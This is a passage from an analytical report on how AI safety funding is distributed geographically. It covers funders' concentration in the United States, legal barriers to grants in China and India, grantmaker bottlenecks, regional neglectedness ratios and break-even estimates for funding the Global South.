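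The evidence that work on catastrophic risk takes funding from other work is weak. AI4D's money comes from aid budgets, while the ILINA grants come from donors who care mainly about catastrophic risk, so cancelling one would be unlikely to increase the other. Responsible AI already gets most of the funding in Africa.

The case for displacement is stronger for attention. A ministry may have only two or three people who understand AI, and if they spend a month on biological misuse, they can't spend it on welfare algorithms. ILINA's list of research topics openly included making governments more concerned about existential risk. Whether shifting their attention this way would be a loss depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much a Kenyan or Brazilian official could do to prevent it. Data on grants won't settle the question of displacement for people who disagree on those two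 points.

The usual reply is that the two concerns overlap, most obviously in language. Safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data, or when a user mixes languages, and a fix made in English may not work in other languages. Orembo cites translation systems that rendered antibiotics as insecticides, an error that could kill a patient today. If a model's safeguards are weaker in the same language, someone could use the model to get help with a weapon that might harm people anywhere.

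Both problems need people who speak the language well and can judge a model's answers. Work on them could share translators, computing power and perhaps an institute. But funders couldn't rely on one test to cover both, because a model that translates every drug name correctly may also give clear instructions for making a poison, and one that refuses all dangerous requests may be useless to a nurse.

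The Latin American map's compiler sees another overlap in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. This resembles the region's long-standing fear of losing control over its own affairs. The overlap is weaker than the one with language, because Brazil could lose influence to companies in California, a serious political problem, while those companies' managers remained fully in charge of their AI systems.

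The overlap is smallest for technical research on loss of control. A credit-scoring system can exclude informal workers without using a frontier model, and better tests for deception wouldn't help those workers. Researchers with enough computing power can study whether a model deceives its evaluators from almost anywhere, working in English, so having staff who speak Yoruba or Guaraní gives a laboratory no particular advantage.

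## Why the money concentrates, and what that says about priorities

AI safety funders openly put the United States first. Their spending also suggests that they put China, India, Africa and Latin America last, although none of the main funders has published such a ranking. This implicit prioritization, inferred from spending, is probably misleading for China, because the largest funder is looking for ways to do more there. For Africa and Latin America, the way funders look for grantees could produce much of the pattern even if they had no opinion about either region.

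### Four explanations and what each predicts

There are four main explanations for the concentration:

- Funders deliberately focus on countries with frontier developers.
- Grantmakers find projects through people they already know.
- Laws and politics stop money from crossing certain borders.
- Few people outside the United States and Britain have projects ready to fund.

The table shows how much funding each explanation would lead one to expect in each place, with the known pattern in the last row.

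| Explanation | United States | China | India | Africa and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on frontier developers | High | Substantial | Low | Low |
| Personal networks | High | Low | Low | Low, except for groups with ties to funders |
| Legal and political barriers | High | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Few fundable applicants | High | Substantial | Some | Low, but existing groups have enough money |
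| Known pattern | High | Almost none | Almost none | Very low, and existing groups are short of money |

All four explanations predict a lot of money in the United States, so the American share, the most reliable figure available, doesn't help in choosing between them.

Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina place far fewer limits on foreign grants than China or India do, so legal barriers can't explain why Africa and Latin America receive so little AI safety funding. A shortage of applicants can't fully explain it either. If it did, the few existing groups would have plenty of money, but the directors of the Buenos Aires hub were paying staff themselves and the East African group was asking for as little as $500.

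### The China test

If funding depended only on where frontier developers are based, China would be the second-largest recipient. Its best open-weight models are some months behind the American frontier, and no third country has developers of its own that are as close.

Known grants to China fall far short of that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 round sent nothing to China, and the Packard Foundation's money for scientific dialogues went to an organisation based outside the country. The biggest unknown is Astralis, which plans to give around $100m in 2026. Even if half of that went to China, a generous assumption for a foundation that also covers Europe and the rest of Asia, China would get less than 3 percent of the $1.85bn that the main funders expect to give. The Astralis grantees that Manifund names are a team working on EU law, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon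 Institute in Geneva. The foundation may also have Chinese grantees that it prefers not to name.

So the frontier-developer explanation fails in its simplest form. Either funders have some other reason to care less about China than about American developers, or they want to spend more in China but have trouble doing so.

Some evidence suggests that funders would like to spend more on work involving China. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 recruitment page, sought a China specialist fluent in Mandarin to find ways to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and cooperation between China and the West. But this was a single post on a team that directed over $140m in 2025, and the same page sought one or more specialists in American policy.

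In cause-selection terms, China seems to score high on importance and low on tractability. It may also be less neglected than it looks from a grant list, because the state and universities already pay most of its safety researchers. Some money meant to affect China goes to people in Oxford or Geneva, so China's share would be larger if funding were sorted by purpose rather than location.

### Legal barriers to foreign grants

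Legal barriers explain a good deal about China, something about India and very little about anywhere else.

China's law on foreign nonprofits, in force since January 2017, puts them under police supervision. A foreign foundation can register a representative office with an approved Chinese body as its sponsor. Otherwise it can run a temporary project of up to a year through a Chinese partner, which must file the project with the authorities. A foundation that has done neither may not pay anyone in mainland China to carry out activities on its behalf, and people there may not accept the money.

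The law allows foreign nonprofits to work in science and education, which leaves some room for AI safety. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under separate rules, so a joint project between Oxford and Tsinghua is much easier to arrange than a Californian foundation's grant to independent researchers in Beijing. The law also bars foreign nonprofits from political activities, which makes research on government AI policy riskier to fund than research on interpretability.

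American politics adds another obstacle. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety network, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid cash grants, but a foundation that also funds policy work in Washington might be reluctant to make a grant it could have to explain to Congress.

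India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act requires Indian nonprofits to register with the Home Ministry before accepting foreign money, or to get permission for a specific grant from a specific donor. Registration normally requires three years of activity and a minimum level of past spending, which rules out most new groups. Since 2020 the act has also capped administrative costs at 20 percent of foreign money and forbidden recipients to pass any of it on to other organisations.

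The ban on regranting foreign money is especially awkward for field-building, because funders often start work in a new place by giving a lump sum to one hub, which then supports smaller groups that the funder has no time to assess. An Indian hub couldn't do this with foreign money. Large, established institutions have an easier time, and Google's $1m for the centre at IIT Madras shows that foreign money can reach Indian AI research.

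American tax law makes foreign grants more expensive wherever they go. A private foundation has two main options:

1. It can establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity.
2. It can take "expenditure responsibility", which means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing an agreement that limits how it uses the money, and collecting reports on what it spent.

A foundation that does neither generally owes a 20 percent tax on the grant. The paperwork takes nearly as long for $20,000 as for $2m, so it discourages small grants most. Many foreign projects avoid the problem by using an American fiscal sponsor, as teams in Oxford and Nairobi did in the SFF round. But the rules are the same for Britain and Kenya, so they can't explain why British groups receive so much more.

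### Eligibility rules and earmarks

Only a small part of AI safety money is formally restricted by country. Mercor's $5m fund is limited to applicants in the United States and Britain, and pays the researcher's institution. AI Forge, the DARPA and National Science Foundation programme, offers US universities about $1.5m each for a year's research on subjects such as interpretability and control. The largest earmark is NVIDIA's computing power for British research, nominally worth $50m a year.

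Even if AI Forge made ten awards, the three together would total $70m, less than 4 percent of what the main funders expect to give in 2026, so abolishing every such rule would barely change where the money is concentrated.

The rules also aren't unique to AI safety. Humanity AI (2026), an American funding initiative, opened a $10m call for community projects on AI in education, work and the arts, and limited it to US-based nonprofits. Public agencies usually spend at home too, though they don't have to. The British AI Security Institute, for example, opened its Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, to researchers worldwide.

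Funders' preferences about where people work may matter more than formal rules. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power, and gives priority to projects whose staff want to be active, in-person members of its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Its grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, about what a new group in Latin America or Africa might ask for. The network is spreading a little, with the addition of a community node in Cape Town.

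BlueDot Impact's move to San Francisco could have a similar effect. The organisation is building a downtown campus for more than 200 people. It also runs a five-day incubator in the city, pays participants' expenses and offers up to $200,000 to projects it likes. Someone from Lagos can apply, but would need an American visa and would compete with people who already know the staff from the campus. BlueDot's online courses and small grants don't have these drawbacks.

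The GTR fund in Berlin has no geographic focus. It is too new to show where its €50m will go, but its parent foundation has been making grants since 2023. The foundation's named grantees include the KIRA Center and Safe AI Germany, which both work in Germany, and Apollo Research, which started in London. Grants can therefore end up going to people near a foundation's office even without a rule about countries.

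### A few dozen evaluators

In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and warned that they had low confidence in it. The estimate is probably too low by now, because Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams alone, though not all of them investigate grants. If the true number is 60, each person is responsible for about $31m of the 2026 money on average.

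Most of these people look for grantees themselves. The five largest funders expect to provide nearly nine-tenths of the 2026 total, and at the start of November only Coefficient Giving had an open call for proposals. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests outside its occasional calls, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money. The SFF takes applications, but over 95 percent of those it evaluated in past rounds had also won a faster "speculation grant" from one of a group of trusted individuals, who now number about 40.

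Critics argue that this system filters out good applicants in places where evaluators have few contacts. An evaluator can ask a former colleague about an applicant in Berkeley, but has to judge a stranger in Jakarta by other signs, such as a well-known university, a publication record or an earlier grant from a trusted funder. People who draft policy or teach courses in their spare time may have none of these, however good their work is. Hiring more evaluators from the same universities and cities would increase the number of grants but do little to help these applicants.

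The filter would work this way even if evaluators had no preference for any country. An evaluator who has to place $31m in a working year of 1,800 hours must place about $17,000 an hour. At that rate, the $5,000 that the East African group hoped for corresponds to 17 minutes of work, and the $27,000 for salaries in Buenos Aires to about an hour and a half. Checking an unfamiliar group on another continent takes longer than that. A $5m renewal for a laboratory in California is a much better use of the evaluator's week. Most groups in Africa and Latin America are small, so they lose out as a side effect.

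BlueDot's rapid grants partly fix this. They provide up to $20,000 after a 15-minute application, with a decision in five days on average. However, they can't cover two years of salaries for a group.

#### Evidence for and against the network explanation

The Czech Republic has no frontier developer and little influence over those elsewhere, but Prague has a research group that AI safety funders have known for years. The SFF recommended $1.58m for that group alone in its 2026 round, almost three times as much as for all of Africa. Personal networks explain this better than a focus on frontier developers does. The Nairobi programme also fits that explanation, since its coordinator studied at Harvard and Cambridge.

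The way funders hire evaluators may also help concentrate the money, although the evidence is thin. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, and gave four colleagues as examples. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. On its recruitment page, Coefficient Giving also asks for familiarity with the field of catastrophic risk. It strongly prefers Washington for its US policy specialists and the San Francisco Bay Area for its special projects team, while other teams accept people anywhere.

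However, Muehlhauser wrote that much of the team's success in starting new organisations had come from founders outside its immediate networks. This shows that the team can find people it doesn't know when it looks for them, but not that it looks in Nairobi or São Paulo, since a founder outside its networks could also be a cybersecurity executive in Virginia.

### Are there too few projects to fund?

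Funders often say that good proposals are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that colleagues who looked for missed opportunities were somewhat surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones they found. According to Muehlhauser, his team shifted from waiting for applications to creating organisations because many important gaps had attracted no good applications. The team picks a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, and recruits a founder to fill it.

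Coefficient Giving nevertheless says its biggest constraint is "people, not funding", meaning its own staff. Its record supports this. Its technical safety team tripled in size between 2024 and 2025, the team's grants rose from $40m to over $140m, and by its own judgement each dollar did about as much good as before. If the limit had been a shortage of fundable projects, the extra staff should have had to fund worse ones.

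Limited staff time also affects how funders respond to scarcity. Creating an organisation takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing a grant, and Coefficient Giving closed a public call for AI governance proposals partly to free up staff to create organisations. That may well have been the right decision for reducing risk. But an open call is one of the few ways people can be considered if no grantmaker has met them, because grantmakers decide where to start looking when they search for founders themselves.

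More acceptable projects seek small grants than the available money can fund. In 2026, a $1m round run through grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. The results don't show how many of these were outside the United States and Britain.

The blogger Scott Alexander, responding to Muehlhauser's post, doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was as serious as described and named five organisations that could each use another $10m. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for many reasons, for example because it wants a wider range of donors or because the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's standard. Alexander had put the list together quickly to make a point, but all five organisations were American or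 British, which suggests where informed people tend to think of sending money first.

The supply of good applicants also depends on earlier grants. In 2019, when a funder could easily have said that hardly anyone was qualified to do this work, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by some Stanford students. The project became MATS, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff and now runs several far larger cohorts a year. Latin America lacks experienced applicants today partly because it has had little money of this kind and some of its programmes have closed.

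An open competition would test the supply of good applicants better than a search by grantmakers. In climate technology, a $100m prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air drew 1,300 teams from 88 countries, and the winner works with small farms in India. AI safety research needs different skills and might not attract as many strong teams. But nobody has yet run an AI safety contest on that scale, so the claim that good applicants are scarce outside the usual countries remains mostly untested.

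### What funders say about places

Funders that state a geographic priority usually choose the United States. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, an advertisement for one to three jobs in 2026, describes American AI policy as one of the organisation's main programme priorities. Coefficient Giving's governance team funds work on how governments and companies control the most capable systems. It also supports international policy work, but wants American grantmakers to build political coalitions and connect technical experts with policymakers in Washington. Funders prioritize the United States deliberately because most frontier developers are there.

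Astralis Foundation has nearly the opposite strategy. Its job advertisement *AI Governance Fund Lead*, written when its main fund had raised only $5.8m, lists policy in Europe and China as the fund's primary focus. The foundation argued that European and Chinese rules would strongly affect how AI develops everywhere, but that work on them had little money and expertise relative to its importance. This argument applies Coefficient Giving's definition of neglectedness to regions. The fund aimed to become the leading grantmaker outside the United States for international AI governance within three years.

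The advertisement also says that European money "commands a premium". A think tank in Brussels or Berlin may lose credibility with officials if an American billionaire funds it, and by early 2025 Dustin Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding many non-American think tanks that worried about this. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grants, because they include work it is badly placed to fund. So some of the concentration in American money reflects a division of labour, which works only if other donors are large enough to fund their share. Astralis, at about $100m a year, is a tenth of Coefficient Giving's size.

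Funders' priorities for the rest of the world are clearest in a call for proposals on "middle powers", which Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic in autumn 2026. It offered around $10m, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Its examples were Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU.

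No country in Africa or Latin America was on the list, and neither was India, despite its enormous market and many software engineers. The funders said the list wasn't fixed and that they would consider other plausible middle powers, so a strong proposal from India or Brazil might have succeeded. They chose countries for their leverage, including capital, a large market, diplomatic weight and capable government. Those criteria rank countries by how much they could influence AI development, so a country whose people had a great deal to lose from a catastrophe could still rank near the bottom.

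## How neglected the other regions are, by different yardsticks

Latin America gets at most a fortieth of the AI safety money it would get if funders divided their grants by population. If they divided grants by where companies build frontier models, the region might already be getting more than its share. The same ratio covers both comparisons:

neglectedness ratio = region's share of AI safety funding ÷ region's share of the yardstick

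A ratio of 1 is a proportional share. The lower the ratio, the more neglected the region is by that yardstick.

### Latin America, step by step

Coefficient Giving has given roughly $800,000 for AI safety in Latin America, which has about 8 percent of the world's people. Its two relevant funds gave $409m worldwide in 2025.

$0.8m ÷ $409m = 0.2%

0.2% ÷ 8% = 0.025, or one fortieth

The 0.2 percent figure is too high because it compares several years' giving to Latin America ($800,000) with one year's giving overall ($409m). The region's oldest AI safety programmes date from 2022, which suggests the $800,000 covers about four years. If Coefficient Giving had given $409m in each of those years, Latin America's share would be 0.05 percent and its ratio 0.006. The funder gave less in the earlier years, so the true share is probably between 0.05 and 0.2 percent.

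Using AI users instead of population changes little. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people use generative AI, and 15.4 percent of those in the Global South. If Latin America matches the Southern average, its share of users is:

8% × (15.4 ÷ 17.8) = 7%

ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives a much higher figure of 14 percent, but that figure is for visits to AI tools. Both figures could be right, since one user can make many visits. On ECLAC's figure, the region looks twice as neglected.

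The frontier yardstick gives unstable results for Latin America because no developer there is near the frontier. If we credited the region with 0.1 percent of frontier development, a 0.2 percent share of funding would give a ratio of 2, which means overfunded. With 0.01 percent, the ratio would be 20, and with zero it would be undefined.

Computing capacity is harder to compare because there seems to be no published estimate of the region's share of AI chips. Data-centre counts are a poor substitute. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* puts Latin America and the Caribbean at 4.8 percent of the world's data centres and China at only 3.7 percent, although China ranks second in computing capacity. The region's share of global AI investment, 1.12 percent in ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, is probably a better proxy and gives a ratio of 0.04 to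 0.18. The same index puts 90 percent of the region's supercomputing capacity in Brazil, so a regional average describes most of the other countries poorly.

### All four regions

The next table has the yardstick shares for each region. Several are rough, for reasons given below it.

| Region | Population | AI users | Frontier models | AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17% | about 15% | 20% (assumed) | about 10% |
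| India | 18% | about 16% | close to 0 | at least 0.2% |
| Africa | 20% | 17% at most | close to 0 | 0.2% |
| Latin America | 8% | about 7% | close to 0 | about 1% (AI investment) |

**AI users.** The user shares for China, India and Africa are calculated the same way as Latin America's, on the assumption that every region matches the Southern average. Africa's true share is probably well below 17 percent, since a smaller proportion of Africans are online and a larger proportion are children. The underlying estimates start from anonymous data on Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in access to devices (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). This method works less well where few people use those products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns about thin coverage in parts of China. Microsoft's rates imply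 that about 69 percent of the world's AI users live in the Global South, and this broad pattern is more reliable than the regional shares.

**Frontier models.** The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated computing power used to train the models in a database of notable AI systems. In the August 2026 update, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The 20 percent share for China is an assumption about how the two countries divide that total. If China's share were 10 percent, its ratio would double.

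**Computing capacity.** China's share ranges from about 5 to 15 percent, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity built since 2022 ended up in China, against 72 percent in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which may be a third of the country's total. Measured by the performance of large chip clusters, China had 15 percent in Epoch AI's data for May 2025, a figure that MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* still used in February 2026.

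India's 0.2 percent is probably too low. The government's Press Information Bureau counted more than 38,000 processors in the national AI programme in early 2026, and Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Some of India's processors may be weaker than an H100, but the count also omits private data centres, which probably affects the figure more.

The African number is an analyst's estimate in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. ITWeb reports that Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's capacity across data centres of every kind. But it also reports 360 megawatts in Africa and 5.5 gigawatts worldwide, which would make Africa's share 6.5 percent. The world total is probably wrong, since 360 megawatts is 0.6 percent of about 60 gigawatts.

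In the ratios below, Africa's share of funding is the roughly $0.8m for the ILINA Program and the Cape Town fellowship, divided by the $1.85bn that the main funders expect to give in 2026. China's upper figure assumes that half of Astralis Foundation's money goes there, which is generous.

| Region | Share of safety funding | By population | By AI users | By frontier models | By computing capacity |
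|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–2.7% | 0–0.16 | 0–0.18 | 0–0.14 | 0–0.27 |
| India | none known | 0 | 0 | no usable ratio | 0 |
| Africa | 0.04% | 0.002 | 0.002 | no usable ratio | 0.2 |
| Latin America | 0.05–0.2% | 0.006–0.025 | 0.007–0.03 | no usable ratio | 0.04–0.18 |

Africa gets about a five-hundredth of the funding it would get if the money were divided by population, but about a fifth of what it would get if the money were divided by computing capacity. Its low level of AI infrastructure therefore accounts for most of the gap, though not all of it. Dividing the 2026 funding by computing capacity would give Africa $3.7m, more than four times what it seems to get.

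The United States received 71 to 78 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which is almost exactly proportional to its 72 percent share of the world's computing capacity. But its share of the round is about 18 times its share of the world's population.

India's zeros reflect how little is known about grants there. Including the Indian government's programme, at just under $500,000 a year, would give India a ratio of about 0.0015 by population and 0.1 by computing capacity. Even these ratios overstate India's AI safety funding, because much of the programme is for responsible AI.

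China's ratio changes most when domestic resources are counted. With a cautious correction for missing research groups, China has an estimated 10 percent of the world's AI safety staff. It also has 10 percent of computing capacity, so its ratio is 1, which means no neglect by this measure.

### Why a low ratio isn't enough

A region's ratio can rise without anyone being better off. If Coefficient Giving halved its giving everywhere except Latin America, Latin America's ratio would nearly double, but the region would receive no more money. A funder could also raise the ratio by moving a workshop from Berkeley to São Paulo.

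A ratio of 1 is also not a sensible target by every yardstick. Eight percent of the 2026 money is $148m, or 185 times what Coefficient Giving is thought to have spent in Latin America so far. The region has no permanent safety laboratory and perhaps a few dozen people who could run a project. Most of that $148m would go to people with no experience of the work, or to people who relabelled existing proposals as "AI safety".

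A low ratio suggests that returns haven't had much chance to diminish. Funders usually pay for the best opportunities first, so the next million dollars does less good than the last. A region that has never received a million dollars may still have its best opportunities unfunded. Whether these are better than the next opportunity in Washington or London depends on how fast returns diminish and how much more useful funding is in those cities to begin with.

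#### The first million against the next one

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a region has $200,000 a year for AI safety, Washington and London together have $200m, and a funder has another $1m to give.

Call the *head start* of Washington and London the number of times more good a dollar would do there if both places had the same amount of money already. It covers everything that makes those cities better places to work, such as access to officials and developers. The million does more good in the region as long as the head start is below this break-even point:

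break-even = [f(1.2) − f(0.2)] ÷ [f(201) − f(200)]

Here *f* describes how much good a given amount of spending does, in millions of dollars. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every doubling of spending does the same amount of good:

[ln(1.2) − ln(0.2)] ÷ [ln(201) − ln(200)] = 1.79 ÷ 0.005 = about 360

With logarithmic returns, extra spending does more good in the region unless Washington and London have more than a 360-fold advantage. But logarithmic returns strongly favor places with almost no money. A more cautious assumption is square-root returns, where doing twice the good takes four times the spending.

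The last column of the table is also based on the more realistic assumptions that half of the region's million goes on set-up costs that do no good by themselves, and that the project has a 50% chance of achieving nothing.

| How returns diminish | Break-even head start | With set-up costs and a 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 360 | 125 |
| Square root | 18 | 5.5 |
| Not at all | 1 | 0.25 |

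The answer depends on what the money is for. If the aim is to change an American law on frontier models, Washington's head start is surely in the thousands, and a regional grant does worse under any plausible returns curve. For testing whether safeguards hold up in Yoruba, the head start is probably below 1, because the people who can judge the answers mostly live in Nigeria. For training technical researchers, a head start of 3 to 10 seems a fair guess, since mentors and employers cluster in Berkeley and London. In that range, the regional grant does comfortably better with logarithmic returns, but with square-root returns and the harsher assumptions it could go either way.

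The advantage also shrinks as the region gets more money. By its tenth million, the break-even falls from 360 to about 21 with the logarithm, and from 18 to 4.5 with the square root, even without set-up costs or failures. A good argument for the first million in Latin America is therefore much weaker for the tenth, and hardly bears on whether the region should get $148m.

### The case for concentrating

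Very few people make the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If two or three leading developers adopt a better safety method, it protects people in Lagos and São Paulo even if neither city receives a grant. Researchers near those developers learn sooner which problems matter and can sometimes test ideas on unreleased models.

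Some people in the neglected regions agree. One person who had looked at the options for early-career Chileans concluded that most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. The same person added that many people strongly prefer local projects but usually can't make a strong case that those projects do more good.

The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, one more grant near the developers may change little. A congressional office that already hears from several AI safety groups will learn little from another. Concentration also means that many projects can fail at once for the same reason. When the American government's testing centre stopped publishing its research, every plan that relied on those publications suffered, whoever had paid for it. Developers also cannot control open-weight models once other people run them.

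This reply is stronger for policy work than for technical research. A fifth policy group in Washington competes with the other four for the same meetings. A new interpretability team can pick a problem the others aren't working on, and its results are useful anywhere.

### The case for spreading

Low cost is the easiest argument to quantify. A grant of $1m would pay for 277 of the Buenos Aires hub's six-month, part-time stipends, or for six or seven ordinary Horizon fellows in Washington. The comparison is imperfect, because Buenos Aires doesn't have 277 suitable candidates or enough mentors for them, and a Horizon fellow works full time inside the government that funders most want to influence. But the difference in cost is large enough that the Argentine programme could be good value even if most of its fellows never work in AI safety.

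The argument from untapped talent is that people who could do this work live everywhere, but the training and jobs are available only in some places. AI is already widely used. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Using a chatbot takes much less skill than studying one, so this traffic is better evidence of interest than of skill.

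Latin America's training programmes already send many of their best people abroad, and for technical research that may well be the best use of them. The usual argument for funders bringing talented people to Berkeley or London is that each of them will achieve more there. But relocation doesn't help people who can't get a visa, and it does little for a region's own institutions. A Brazilian researcher in London can't easily teach students in Goiás or answer a ministry's questions at short notice. Brazil has long mediated between larger powers, for example in climate talks, and it will need some experts at home if it is ever to do the same for AI.

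The third argument is that the other regions depend on one or two funders, and recent history supports it. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 small grants a year to individuals and new projects through 2024. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, and a new fund replaced it. The Navigation Fund once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. An organisation in California can usually find another donor nearby, but the Buenos Aires hub would struggle to.

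Only new donors can reduce this dependence, such as national science councils or the Berlin fund that takes applications from anywhere. An extra $1m from Coefficient Giving would give Latin American groups more money but make them even more dependent on that one foundation. A large foundation could still help by funding groups for several years at a time or matching what they raise locally, though matching favours groups that already have donors nearby.

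The amounts at stake are small either way. Dividing the 2026 money in proportion to computing capacity would give India, Africa and Latin America about $28m combined, or 1.5 percent of the total. The loss would barely affect Washington and London, but evaluators would have noticeably more work. The average grant in the $1m grantmaking.ai round was $30,303. At that size, $28m would fund over 900 grants, about eight times as many as the Survival and Flourishing Fund made in its 2026 round. Regional funds could take over most of that work, except in India, where the law forbids passing on foreign money.
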